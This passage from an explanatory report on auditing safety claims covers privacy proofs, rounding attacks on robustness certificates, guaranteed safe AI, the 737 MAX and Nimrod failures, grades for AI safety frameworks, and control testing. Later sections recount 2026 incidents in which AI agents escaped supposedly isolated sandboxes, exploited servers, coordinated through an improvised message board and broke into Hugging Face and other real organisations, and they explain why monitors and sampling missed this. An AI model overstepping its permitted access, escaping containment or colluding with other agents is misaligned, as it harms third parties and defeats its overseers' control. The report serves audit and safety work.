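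The US standards agency NIST gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that, with its software, nobody can re-identify a person in the database. The definition above doesn't support that guarantee, because it only limits how much one record changes the odds. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), NIST's guidance on such claims, became final in March 2025 as Special Publication 800-226. It arranges the factors an evaluator should consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and lists "privacy hazards", the common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. Evaluators following it therefore have to check more than the proof.

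A claim register needs separate rows for claims about the algorithm and claims about the code. Theory can support the claim that the published algorithm has ε = 0.21 under a stated definition of "differ in one record". Only inspecting or testing a particular release of the code can support the claim that the release adds at least as much noise as the algorithm requires. If an audit finds a lower bound on ε above 0.21, at least one of the two claims is false.

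### Certificates that rounding broke

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a different answer. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change smaller than some radius will do this for a given image. Such proofs usually assume the network computes with exact numbers, but computers round to a limited number of digits.

Suppose the smallest change that flips the answer has size 2/3, and the computer rounds this to three decimal places and certifies a radius of 0.667. A change of size 0.6668 is inside that radius but can still flip the answer. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but an attacker can search for them. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports an attack that started from an unmodified test image and changed the classifier's answer while staying inside the certified radius. Jia and Rinard had independently exploited rounding in *Exploiting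 Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), but their attack point lay outside the certified radius of the original image.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* fixes the rounding problem with interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with a pair of numbers certain to enclose the true value. In the example, the computer would find that the radius lies between 0.666 and 0.667 and certify 0.666. More recent work has gone further, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a formally verified certifier and a method for sound verification with rounded numbers.

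Even with these repairs, the verified network may not be the one customers use. Companies often compress a network after training by storing its weights with fewer digits, and verifiers designed for the uncompressed form may not work for the compressed one. An auditor with a robustness certificate should ask whether it covers the compressed version.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Privacy and robustness proofs concern narrow properties of a calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, and they call the family of approaches that aim for this "guaranteed safe AI". These approaches have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A mathematical safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Using the world model, a verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification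 or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

One example is an AI system that decides whether a laboratory machine may make a requested DNA sequence. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each sequence, the verifier has to establish that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

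The paper grades the possible versions of each part.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
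| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Test templates with random contents |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Automated search for failures from inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | Automated search that also uses internal states |
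| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with the use of internal states |
| 8 | | | Level 7 with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including formal proof |
| 10 | | | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to check |

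Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The levels rank how much safety each version would give if it worked, and equal numbers on different scales do not mean equal strength. "Level 4 world model" therefore describes a design until somebody has built the model and checked it. The weakest part also limits the whole guarantee, so even a flawless proof relative to a level 1 world model only proves something about a simulator that nobody understands.

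### Whether anyone can validate the world model

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a symbolic model of the world good enough to guarantee physical outcomes. His main example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that its software was free of certain internal bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, programming faults account for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

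He finds the DNA example even harder. He argues that to predict what an unfamiliar virus will do to a person, scientists would have to simulate a human body of some 36 trillion cells over years. In 2022 the leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

The 2024 paper contains both the proposal Dickson criticizes and a much more modest one, a machine that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". A commenter on Dickson's post thought the criticism unfair because of the modest proposal. That proposal needs only a list of forbidden sequences and a proof about the machine's controls, but the stronger one needs a bound on the risk of any possible sequence, and Dickson's objection to it seems to hold.

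*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of that paper's co-authors, accepts that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be sound without being exact. If a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and the prediction is true, a proof can build on it. Modellers can likewise allow for a range of human behaviour without predicting what anyone will do. While the system runs, a monitor would compare observations with the model and switch to a simpler, trusted controller when they diverge. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

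The reply explains how to write a cautious model, but someone still has to establish that the temperature stays below 50. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most p at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 1,000 and n at 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%. The value of p has to come from observation, not proof, so the support for the guarantee is partly empirical. The reply's example of a good simplification is a table-tennis robot whose designers modelled the soft rubber of its bat with three extra springs, and that model has no certified limit on its error.

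The guarantee is conditional on the model, and the monitor checks whether that condition holds. One commenter on the reply, who called it "risible" to claim that useful sound models are feasible, therefore went too far in adding that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. But once a safety claim depends on the monitor, an auditor also needs evidence that the monitor detects divergence from the model in time and that the fallback controller works.

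Research since then has not closed the gap for the physical world. In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed guaranteed safety by design as a research area and noted that verifiable world models "remain challenging to construct". Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme in this area. Its revised plan, the *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, includes open-source tools that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified software and other artefacts. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page includes a call for proposals to build security-critical software whose key properties have machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Eight further projects, sharing £22 million, will test whether AI can help to prove properties of production software and hardware.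 These experiments are under way, and their funding is not evidence that the method works.

Software is a sensible place to begin because the code covered by a proof can be the same code that is deployed. Despite his scepticism, Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work. Even with software, the proof may not match the deployed system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical behaviour of the hardware that violated the proofs' assumptions.

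## Checking claims supported by architectural design

Under support by design, the shop's register lists version 7 of a network diagram in which the pricing agents can reach the catalogue only through the authorisation gate. From the diagram alone, an auditor can check whether the design includes a safeguard against unauthorised price changes, whether the safeguard is placed where it can stop one, and whether it would be enough if engineers built everything as drawn. The auditor needs other evidence to check whether they did.

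Design evidence is better at refuting a claim than at establishing one. If the diagram includes a second route that bypasses the gate, the claim that every change passes the gate is doubtful, and the auditor can send it back before testing. If there is no second route, the claim has passed only the easiest check. Auditors of business controls call a report on design alone Type 1, and a report that also covers operation over a period Type 2.

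### Reviewing a design

A review starts from a list of hazards and looks for the safeguard against each one. The aircraft software standard DO-178C requires this sort of tracing in both directions, and Zietsman notes that code nobody required counts as a fault in the submission even if it runs perfectly. Safeguards can be traced the same way. Suppose the shop lists "agent changes a price without authorisation" and "agent sets a price of zero". The gate covers the first hazard, but nothing covers the second, because an agent with a valid authorisation can still enter the wrong price. Tracing from safeguards back to hazards, the reviewer may find a limit on price changes per minute that matches no hazard on the list. Either the limit is a leftover or the hazard it was meant to address is missing from the list.

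The reviewer then looks for ways around each safeguard. Most, such as an emergency login, a maintenance script or a manager's right to overrule, exist for good reasons. The design should also specify what happens when the safeguard is unavailable. If a gate lets changes through when the token service is down, an outage removes the safeguard without anyone deciding to bypass it.

Two safeguards protect less than they seem to if they can fail together. Suppose the shop's gate misses 1 bad change in 100, and a separate alarm also misses 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same bad change 1 time in 10,000. But if both read the same permissions database, and the database is wrong for 1 bad change in 1,000, both will miss at least 1 in 1,000, which is at least ten times as often. The diagram would show two boxes in either case, so the reviewer has to find out what each safeguard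 depends on.

Finally, the reviewer adds the design's assumptions about people and suppliers to the register of assumptions, for example that a member of staff will notice an alert within five minutes, or that the cloud provider keeps its clocks accurate. The design can't guarantee that these are true.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air becomes too steep. The fullest account of how the design changed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation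 and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speeds and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing then redesigned MCAS to act at those speeds too and to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. It could also act repeatedly, so the limit on each movement did not limit the total movement.

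The committee quotes a review by an international panel of aviation authorities, which found that the certification plans and some of the safety documents, including the preliminary system safety assessment, still did not describe the extension to low speeds. The assessment therefore can't support any claim about low-speed operation. The quoted passage doesn't give the angle used in the assessment, so it is unclear whether the analysts were still working with 0.6 degrees.

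On the morning Boeing's managers accepted the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot asked an official at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

Boeing told the committee that it had informed regulators of the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded system during test flights. This is compatible with the panel's view that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in fragments, so nobody could easily see what the whole system did. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed its own handling of MCAS. In a draft of that review, it acknowledged gaps in what Boeing had supplied but identified no breach of the rules.

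Aviation has a stricter rule for the software tools that engineers use in certification. According to Zietsman, the standard, DO-330, puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If the tool's operating environment changes, its old approval lapses unless the applicant demonstrates that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, it needs requalifying to an extent that depends on what the change affects, not on the size of the edit. An auditor could apply the same rule to any design document by treating approval of one version as void for the next until someone shows which parts of the old analysis still hold.

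Even an up-to-date assessment would have had to address MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. Each 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS read only one on any flight. The sensors sit on the outside of the nose, where birds and boarding bridges hit them. The committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should lead to a catastrophe. Boeing still used one sensor because its hazard assessment had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as too mild to need a backup.

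That rating relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation as a familiar fault, runaway stabiliser trim, and correct it within four seconds. But a failed sensor also sets off several other warnings at once, and US accident investigators found that Boeing had not evaluated how the combination would affect the crew. The international panel found no studies behind the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots react. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this internally but did not tell the FAA, which had no specific rule requiring it to.

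The four-second assumption led to the mild rating, and the mild rating made one sensor acceptable. With one sensor, the pilots were the only safeguard when it failed. Each step looked reasonable to someone who accepted the previous one. A reviewer who reads the documents one at a time will probably miss how the steps depend on each other, so the assumptions belong in one list.

Boeing had already used the name "MCAS" for a system on a US Air Force tanker. That system took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick. The airliner's MCAS had a different design, so citing the tanker's system would not have supported claims about the airliner.

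### The Nimrod safety case

The 737 MAX hazard was spread across many documents, whereas the hazard that destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod was an unfinished entry in a single document. On 2 September 2006, the reconnaissance aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) was the official inquiry, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave.

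The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for it. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups may overlap, so they may not total 70%. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the 40% included the hazard that killed the crew. The safety case did not address the missing fire suppression.

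Tracing each hazard on the list to a safeguard would have been enough to reject this safety case, without any tests or access to the aircraft. Nobody did so in time, and the inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Officials accepted the completed case during a slide presentation. The crews and engineers who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed.

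Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases in general. Safety cases for older aircraft described the aircraft "as designed", which left out decades of wear. Auditors checked whether people had followed the procedure for producing a safety case, but tended not to ask whether the case was any good. He found the same complaint in the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. An auditor of a design therefore needs to check both whether the design is adequate and whether people comply with it.

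Haddon-Cave's remedies are easy to adopt. He wanted safety cases renamed "risk cases", because a document that sets out to show that something is safe tends to reach that conclusion. He agreed with two safety engineers at the University of York that the case should argue that the risks are controlled and list the places where they aren't yet. He also wanted front-line staff to have a major role in writing it. At an AI company, those would be the engineers on call at night and the people who review flagged conversations, who know which alerts people ignore. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, as Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in *Nimrod Review*, a short public statement. He still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

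### Grades for AI safety frameworks

A safety framework is the closest thing most AI companies publish to an overall safety design. This policy lists the catastrophic risks the company worries about, the tests it will run for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it will add when a model crosses a threshold, and who decides. Some laws now require companies to publish one. A framework is almost entirely a statement of design and intent, describing what the company would do rather than what it has done.

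*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) preserves this distinction by proposing seven criteria in three groups. Effectiveness is about whether the framework would keep risks acceptable "if adhered to", including how credible the plan is and how well it would cope with surprises. Adherence is about whether the company is likely to follow the plan, judging by its feasibility, how the company enforces it and how much freedom its safety staff have. Assurance is about whether the text is clear enough for outsiders to check and whether the company lets them. Only effectiveness is squarely about the design, so a framework could earn an A for it even if nobody followed the plan.

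The main recent set of grades is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies, 37 indicators and six domains, including safety frameworks. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains within their expertise, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains.

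| Company | Published framework | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Overall, Summer 2026 | Overall, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ | D+ | D |
| xAI | Yes | D | D- | F | D |
| Z.ai | No | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | F | D- | D- |
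| DeepSeek | No | F | F | F | D |
| Mistral | No | F | F | F | Not graded |

The two middle columns measure different kinds of support. The risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out, and the institute states that it excludes commitments. Anthropic and xAI do slightly worse on risk assessment than on their frameworks, while Google DeepMind does slightly better. The first two results are what one would expect of companies that write plans more readily than they carry them out, but the differences are too small to support much of a conclusion.

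The experts' comments are more useful than their letter grades, because many of them are the kind of finding a design review should produce. OpenAI's framework lets the company's leadership override its Safety Advisory Group, so the design itself includes a way around a safeguard. The experts could not tell which body at Google DeepMind has the power to halt a release independently of its executives. At xAI, no procedure connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment. Few of the frameworks set numerical thresholds, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has crossed one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do.

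An override can be acceptable, because somebody in a company has to have the last word, and a design that hid this would be worse than one that showed it. An auditor should want a rule that the company records each override, with reasons, where an outsider can read it.

A grade for a framework shows at most how strong informed readers thought the written plan was on the evidence available to them, and it does not measure the document alone. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework and still received D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams, while xAI published one and received D. The institute also says that it cannot verify what companies report and "must assume official reports are truthful". The Index's grades therefore depend on the companies' own accounts more than the word "independent" may suggest.

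Averaging can also hide failing grades. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* notes that a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise. If an A counts as 4 and an F as 0, its average would be 20/7, or about 2.9, which is close to a B. The rubric therefore recommends against a single grade. For anyone who still wants one, it suggests multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that a zero for effectiveness makes the total zero. The Index averages its grades, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information offsets its D+ for existential safety.

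Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek all have lower overall grades than in Winter 2025, and Meta has a higher one. But the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use, and a new expert had joined the panel, so some of the changes may come from how the companies were graded. The letter grades are also not very exact, since OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C in the report's table and a C+ in its text.

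SaferAI, a research nonprofit, also ranks frameworks and updated its ranking in July 2026. Agreement between SaferAI's ranking and the Index would be weaker confirmation than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's framework indicators and evidence. The institute's own experts did the scoring, but any gap in the evidence would affect both ratings.

The Index gets the companies' own accounts mainly from its 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and neither did xAI, for the first time since the first edition. The information sharing indicators include answering the survey and endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company that objects to that call will lose marks for its opinion, which slightly weakens the overall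 grade as a measure of safety practice. The framework grades do not have this problem.

A panel reading published documents is mostly grading a company's plan. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* describes how auditors could apply the same criteria with access to confidential documents, interviews with key staff and visits to watch safety tests. This would let them grade what the company does, but it costs more and works only if the company cooperates.

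### Design claims written as results

In June 2016, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS received faulty data from the angle sensor. Another engineer replied that "MCAS shuts down immediately". On both flights that crashed, the data was faulty and MCAS did not shut down. The committee acknowledges that the reply may have described how MCAS was intended to work.

A safety report can describe a planned control as a working one without anyone meaning to mislead. Engineers ordinarily write specifications in the present tense, as in "the gate rejects expired tokens." When someone copies that sentence into the report, readers take it as a description of the running system. An auditor who finds such a sentence should ask for the date the control went live and, if there isn't one, treat the sentence as a description of a plan.

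The phrase "by design" needs similar care. It is sometimes exact, as when a computer with no network hardware is called offline by design, which an inspector can confirm by opening the machine. More often it takes the place of a test result. If the author cites no test, or cites only another design document, the claim is supported only by design.

A claim about all hazards can hide the same gap. Haddon-Cave cites a warning by the safety engineer Tim Kelly about diagrams that claim all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refer the reader to the hazard log, where the position is less clear-cut. The reader should therefore check the log before accepting the claim.

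Most of these sentences are easy to repair. The figures in the right-hand column are invented.

| As written | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The monitor blocks dangerous requests | The specification requires the monitor to block dangerous requests; the company plans to switch it on in January 2027 |
| The test environment is isolated by design | Version 7 of the network diagram has no route out; nobody has compared it with the machines |
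| All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated | Of 60 hazards in the log, 41 have a tested safeguard, 12 are open and 7 have no severity rating |
| A human reviewer can stop any transaction | The design gives a reviewer 30 seconds to stop a transaction; nobody has measured how long reviewers take |

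## Checking that a safeguard is implemented and works

The shop's register lists one piece of evidence under "support by implementation". On 2 October the team compared September's price history with its authorisations and found a matching authorisation for all 41,208 changes. That is good evidence that no unauthorised change reached the catalogue in September, but weaker evidence that the gate is implemented and works. An auditor still needs to know whether the gate on the servers matches its specification, whether it ran all month, and whether it was the gate that kept unauthorised changes out.

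These questions can have different answers. Engineers may have installed the gate as specified but switched it off for three hours on a sale day to clear a backlog. The gate may have run continuously but accepted expired tokens. It may even have been off for all of September, and the comparison would still show 41,208 matches if the agents happened to get authorisation every time. To find out whether the gate stops anything, somebody has to send it a change it should refuse. Srivastava makes this a requirement of R-BED, which credits a safeguard only when someone has shown that it works under realistic failure.

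*SoulAuth* compares one fixed release of identity software with the architecture its developers had published for it, and reports only "partial conformance". The release kept login software separate from the identities that use it, as the architecture required, but there were gaps in how it tied past logins to a lasting identity. This was a self-assessment, but its partly unfavourable result makes it more believable.

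### Examining, interviewing and testing

SP 800-53A is NIST's guide to assessing the security and privacy controls in its catalogue, SP 800-53. The assessor breaks each control into true-or-false statements, such as "the gate refuses expired tokens", and marks each one "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The guide offers three methods for doing this. Examining means reading, inspecting or observing something, such as a policy, a settings file or an engineer at work. Interviewing means questioning the people who run the control or depend on it. Testing means running the control under set conditions and comparing the result with the expected one.

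Each method has a depth (how closely the assessor looks) and a coverage (how many things the assessor looks at, and which ones). Both can be basic, focused or comprehensive. Here is how the levels might apply to the shop's gate.

| Method | Basic | Focused | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Read the gate's specification and one server's settings | Study the settings of several servers, including those added for sale days | Analyse the code, every server's settings and the history of changes to them |
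| Interview | Ask the team leader general questions | Ask on-call engineers what they do when the token service fails | Put probing questions to engineers, contractors and shop managers, and follow up where their answers differ |
| Test | Submit changes with and without a token, knowing nothing about the gate's internals | Choose test cases using some knowledge of how the gate stores tokens | Choose test cases with full knowledge of the design and code |

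At the basic level, an assessor can establish that a control exists and has no obvious errors. Only the comprehensive level is meant to give grounds for believing that the control works consistently over time. "An assessor tested the gate" could describe any cell in the bottom row, so a register entry should include the test's depth and coverage.

### Design at a date and operation over a period

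Many companies depend on controls at another company, such as a payroll firm or a cloud host. Accountants in the United States examine these "service organisations" under standards from their professional body, the AICPA, and issue two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the organisation has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably as of a single date. This is slightly more than a paper review, because the description has to match a system that exists, but the auditor does not test whether the controls work. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, often six or twelve months, and lists each test with its result.

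Even a clean Type 2 report covers only certain dates and controls. If the cloud host behind the shop's gate has one for the year to 30 June, it doesn't cover September. The host may offer a letter stating that nothing important has changed since June, but that is only the host's own claim. The auditor may also have left out the controls at the host's own suppliers, which the standards allow as long as the report discloses it. The report will also list controls that customers have to operate themselves, and if the shop never set those up, the host's clean report doesn't protect it.

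### Test environments that were not isolated

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each learned that test environments they had treated as cut off from the internet were not.

OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, with some of its usual safeguards off to see what the models can do. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI writes that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The sandboxes shared an internal server that had internet access so that it could fetch software packages for them. In late May, AI agents in training runs used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. From late June, agents being tested found further flaws, some previously unknown, and on 8 July they too reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

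The sandbox seems to have been built more or less as specified, because the package server was part of the design, but it didn't have the intended effect. OpenAI has not published how thorough its earlier testing was, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers had ever attacked the package server.

Monitoring failed in a different way, because OpenAI did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents. A statement such as "we monitor our models' reasoning" would therefore have been true of much of OpenAI's work, but not of these tests, where the models had the fewest other safeguards.

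The technical report that OpenAI published on the same day gives the dates on which its staff or systems noticed something.

| 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
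| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package server | OpenAI took the server offline, closed the routes it knew of and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own tests |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI began stopping runs, linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it the next day |

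Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI did. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had worked out that an autonomous AI system was responsible but did not know which model was behind it.

The alert of 27 June worked, but the people who received it let the run continue. "The monitor detects intrusions" and "an intrusion leads to a stop" are therefore separate claims, and the second depends on tired people with incomplete information. A check on a single date also gives limited assurance. An auditor who visited on 7 July would presumably have found all the new fixes in place, but agents got out by another route on 8 July.

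OpenAI states that its current monitoring system would have caught the relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim rests on tests run afterwards, when OpenAI had already used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's detection of this sort of behaviour, so the result may make the monitor look better than it is. Paging the team also doesn't stop the activity, as the events in June showed. OpenAI has therefore added a rule that, after the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. For now, the only evidence for this rule is its design. Once there are such alerts, an auditor can easily check the rule by comparing the time of each page with the time of each pause.

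METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July. That week, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. So a second isolation claim, that the agents could not communicate with each other, was also false. METR did not set out to confirm OpenAI's own report, and the dates in the table are based on OpenAI's account.

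Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes a safeguard that was absent. Anthropic had a model attempt hacking exercises in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither company knew, and Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between them. Everyone, including the model, took the prompt's description of the intended environment as a description of the actual one.

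OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found six runs in which a model had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed the break-ins. In the most serious case, the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

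Anthropic lists checks that could have prevented this, including testing every path to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs as they ran, and reading transcripts and network records more thoroughly. The first would have taken the least effort, since one attempted connection from an affected machine would have shown that the claim was false. An interviewer might also have found the problem by asking each company separately who had closed the connection. The fault lay between the two organisations, where an audit of either one can easily miss it.

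The first review was also incomplete. Anthropic reported in a September follow-up assessment that it had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but had missed other runs in which one could. It discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the search works, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar kinds of cases the search missed.

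An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, looks similar but belongs in a different row of a register. An Anthropic model also took unauthorised actions on the live internet there, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the testers had given it internet access on purpose. Nobody had claimed that the environment was isolated, so the safeguard to examine is whatever was meant to keep the model within its task.

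### How many trials without a failure

Few organisations can check every use of a control, so auditors usually take a sample, and they need to know how large a clean sample has to be. Suppose a control fails with probability p each time it runs, independently of the other times. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean run of n trials would be surprising for a control that fails so often, and the auditor can rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence. The auditor therefore needs

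(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 10%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.1054, or 28.4, so the auditor needs 29 trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For small rates, n is close to 3/p, so a limit ten times as strict requires about ten times as many trials. Samples small enough to check by hand can therefore rule out only fairly high failure rates. An auditor who checks 25 payments and finds nothing wrong has ruled out only failure rates above about 11%. An auditor who is willing to accept one failure needs more trials, 46 for the 10% limit, and has to make that choice before starting.

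The shop's 41,208 changes are all the changes made in September, so the result for that month needs no formula. If the price history is complete, there were no unauthorised changes. If October's changes are like September's, the same count would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 13,800 for October.

Anthropic's first review shows how easily a sample misses rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in. A reviewer who read 2,995 runs at random would have had about an 88% chance of seeing none of the six. The reviewer would then have correctly concluded that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 went wrong, but would have missed the break-ins at three organisations. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have had to read about 40% of the runs.

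The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the cases the control will handle, which may not hold when an attacker chooses those cases. Suppose the shop's gate wrongly accepts changes to products with one unusual type of code, which make up one in a million ordinary changes. A random sample of 2,995 changes would almost certainly show no failures, and a larger one would hardly help. But anyone who learned of the flaw could use it every time, so the failure rate under attack would be close to 100%. Testers who know how the gate works and adapt as they learn are more likely to find the flaw, but their results don't give a failure rate because their tests aren't a random sample of a defined set of cases.

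Trials also stop being independent when attackers cooperate. After one agent in OpenAI's July evaluations found a way around a control, it could post the method on the message board for others to use. Even a thousand trials with isolated agents therefore give an auditor only weak evidence of how a control would perform against a thousand agents that can learn from each other.

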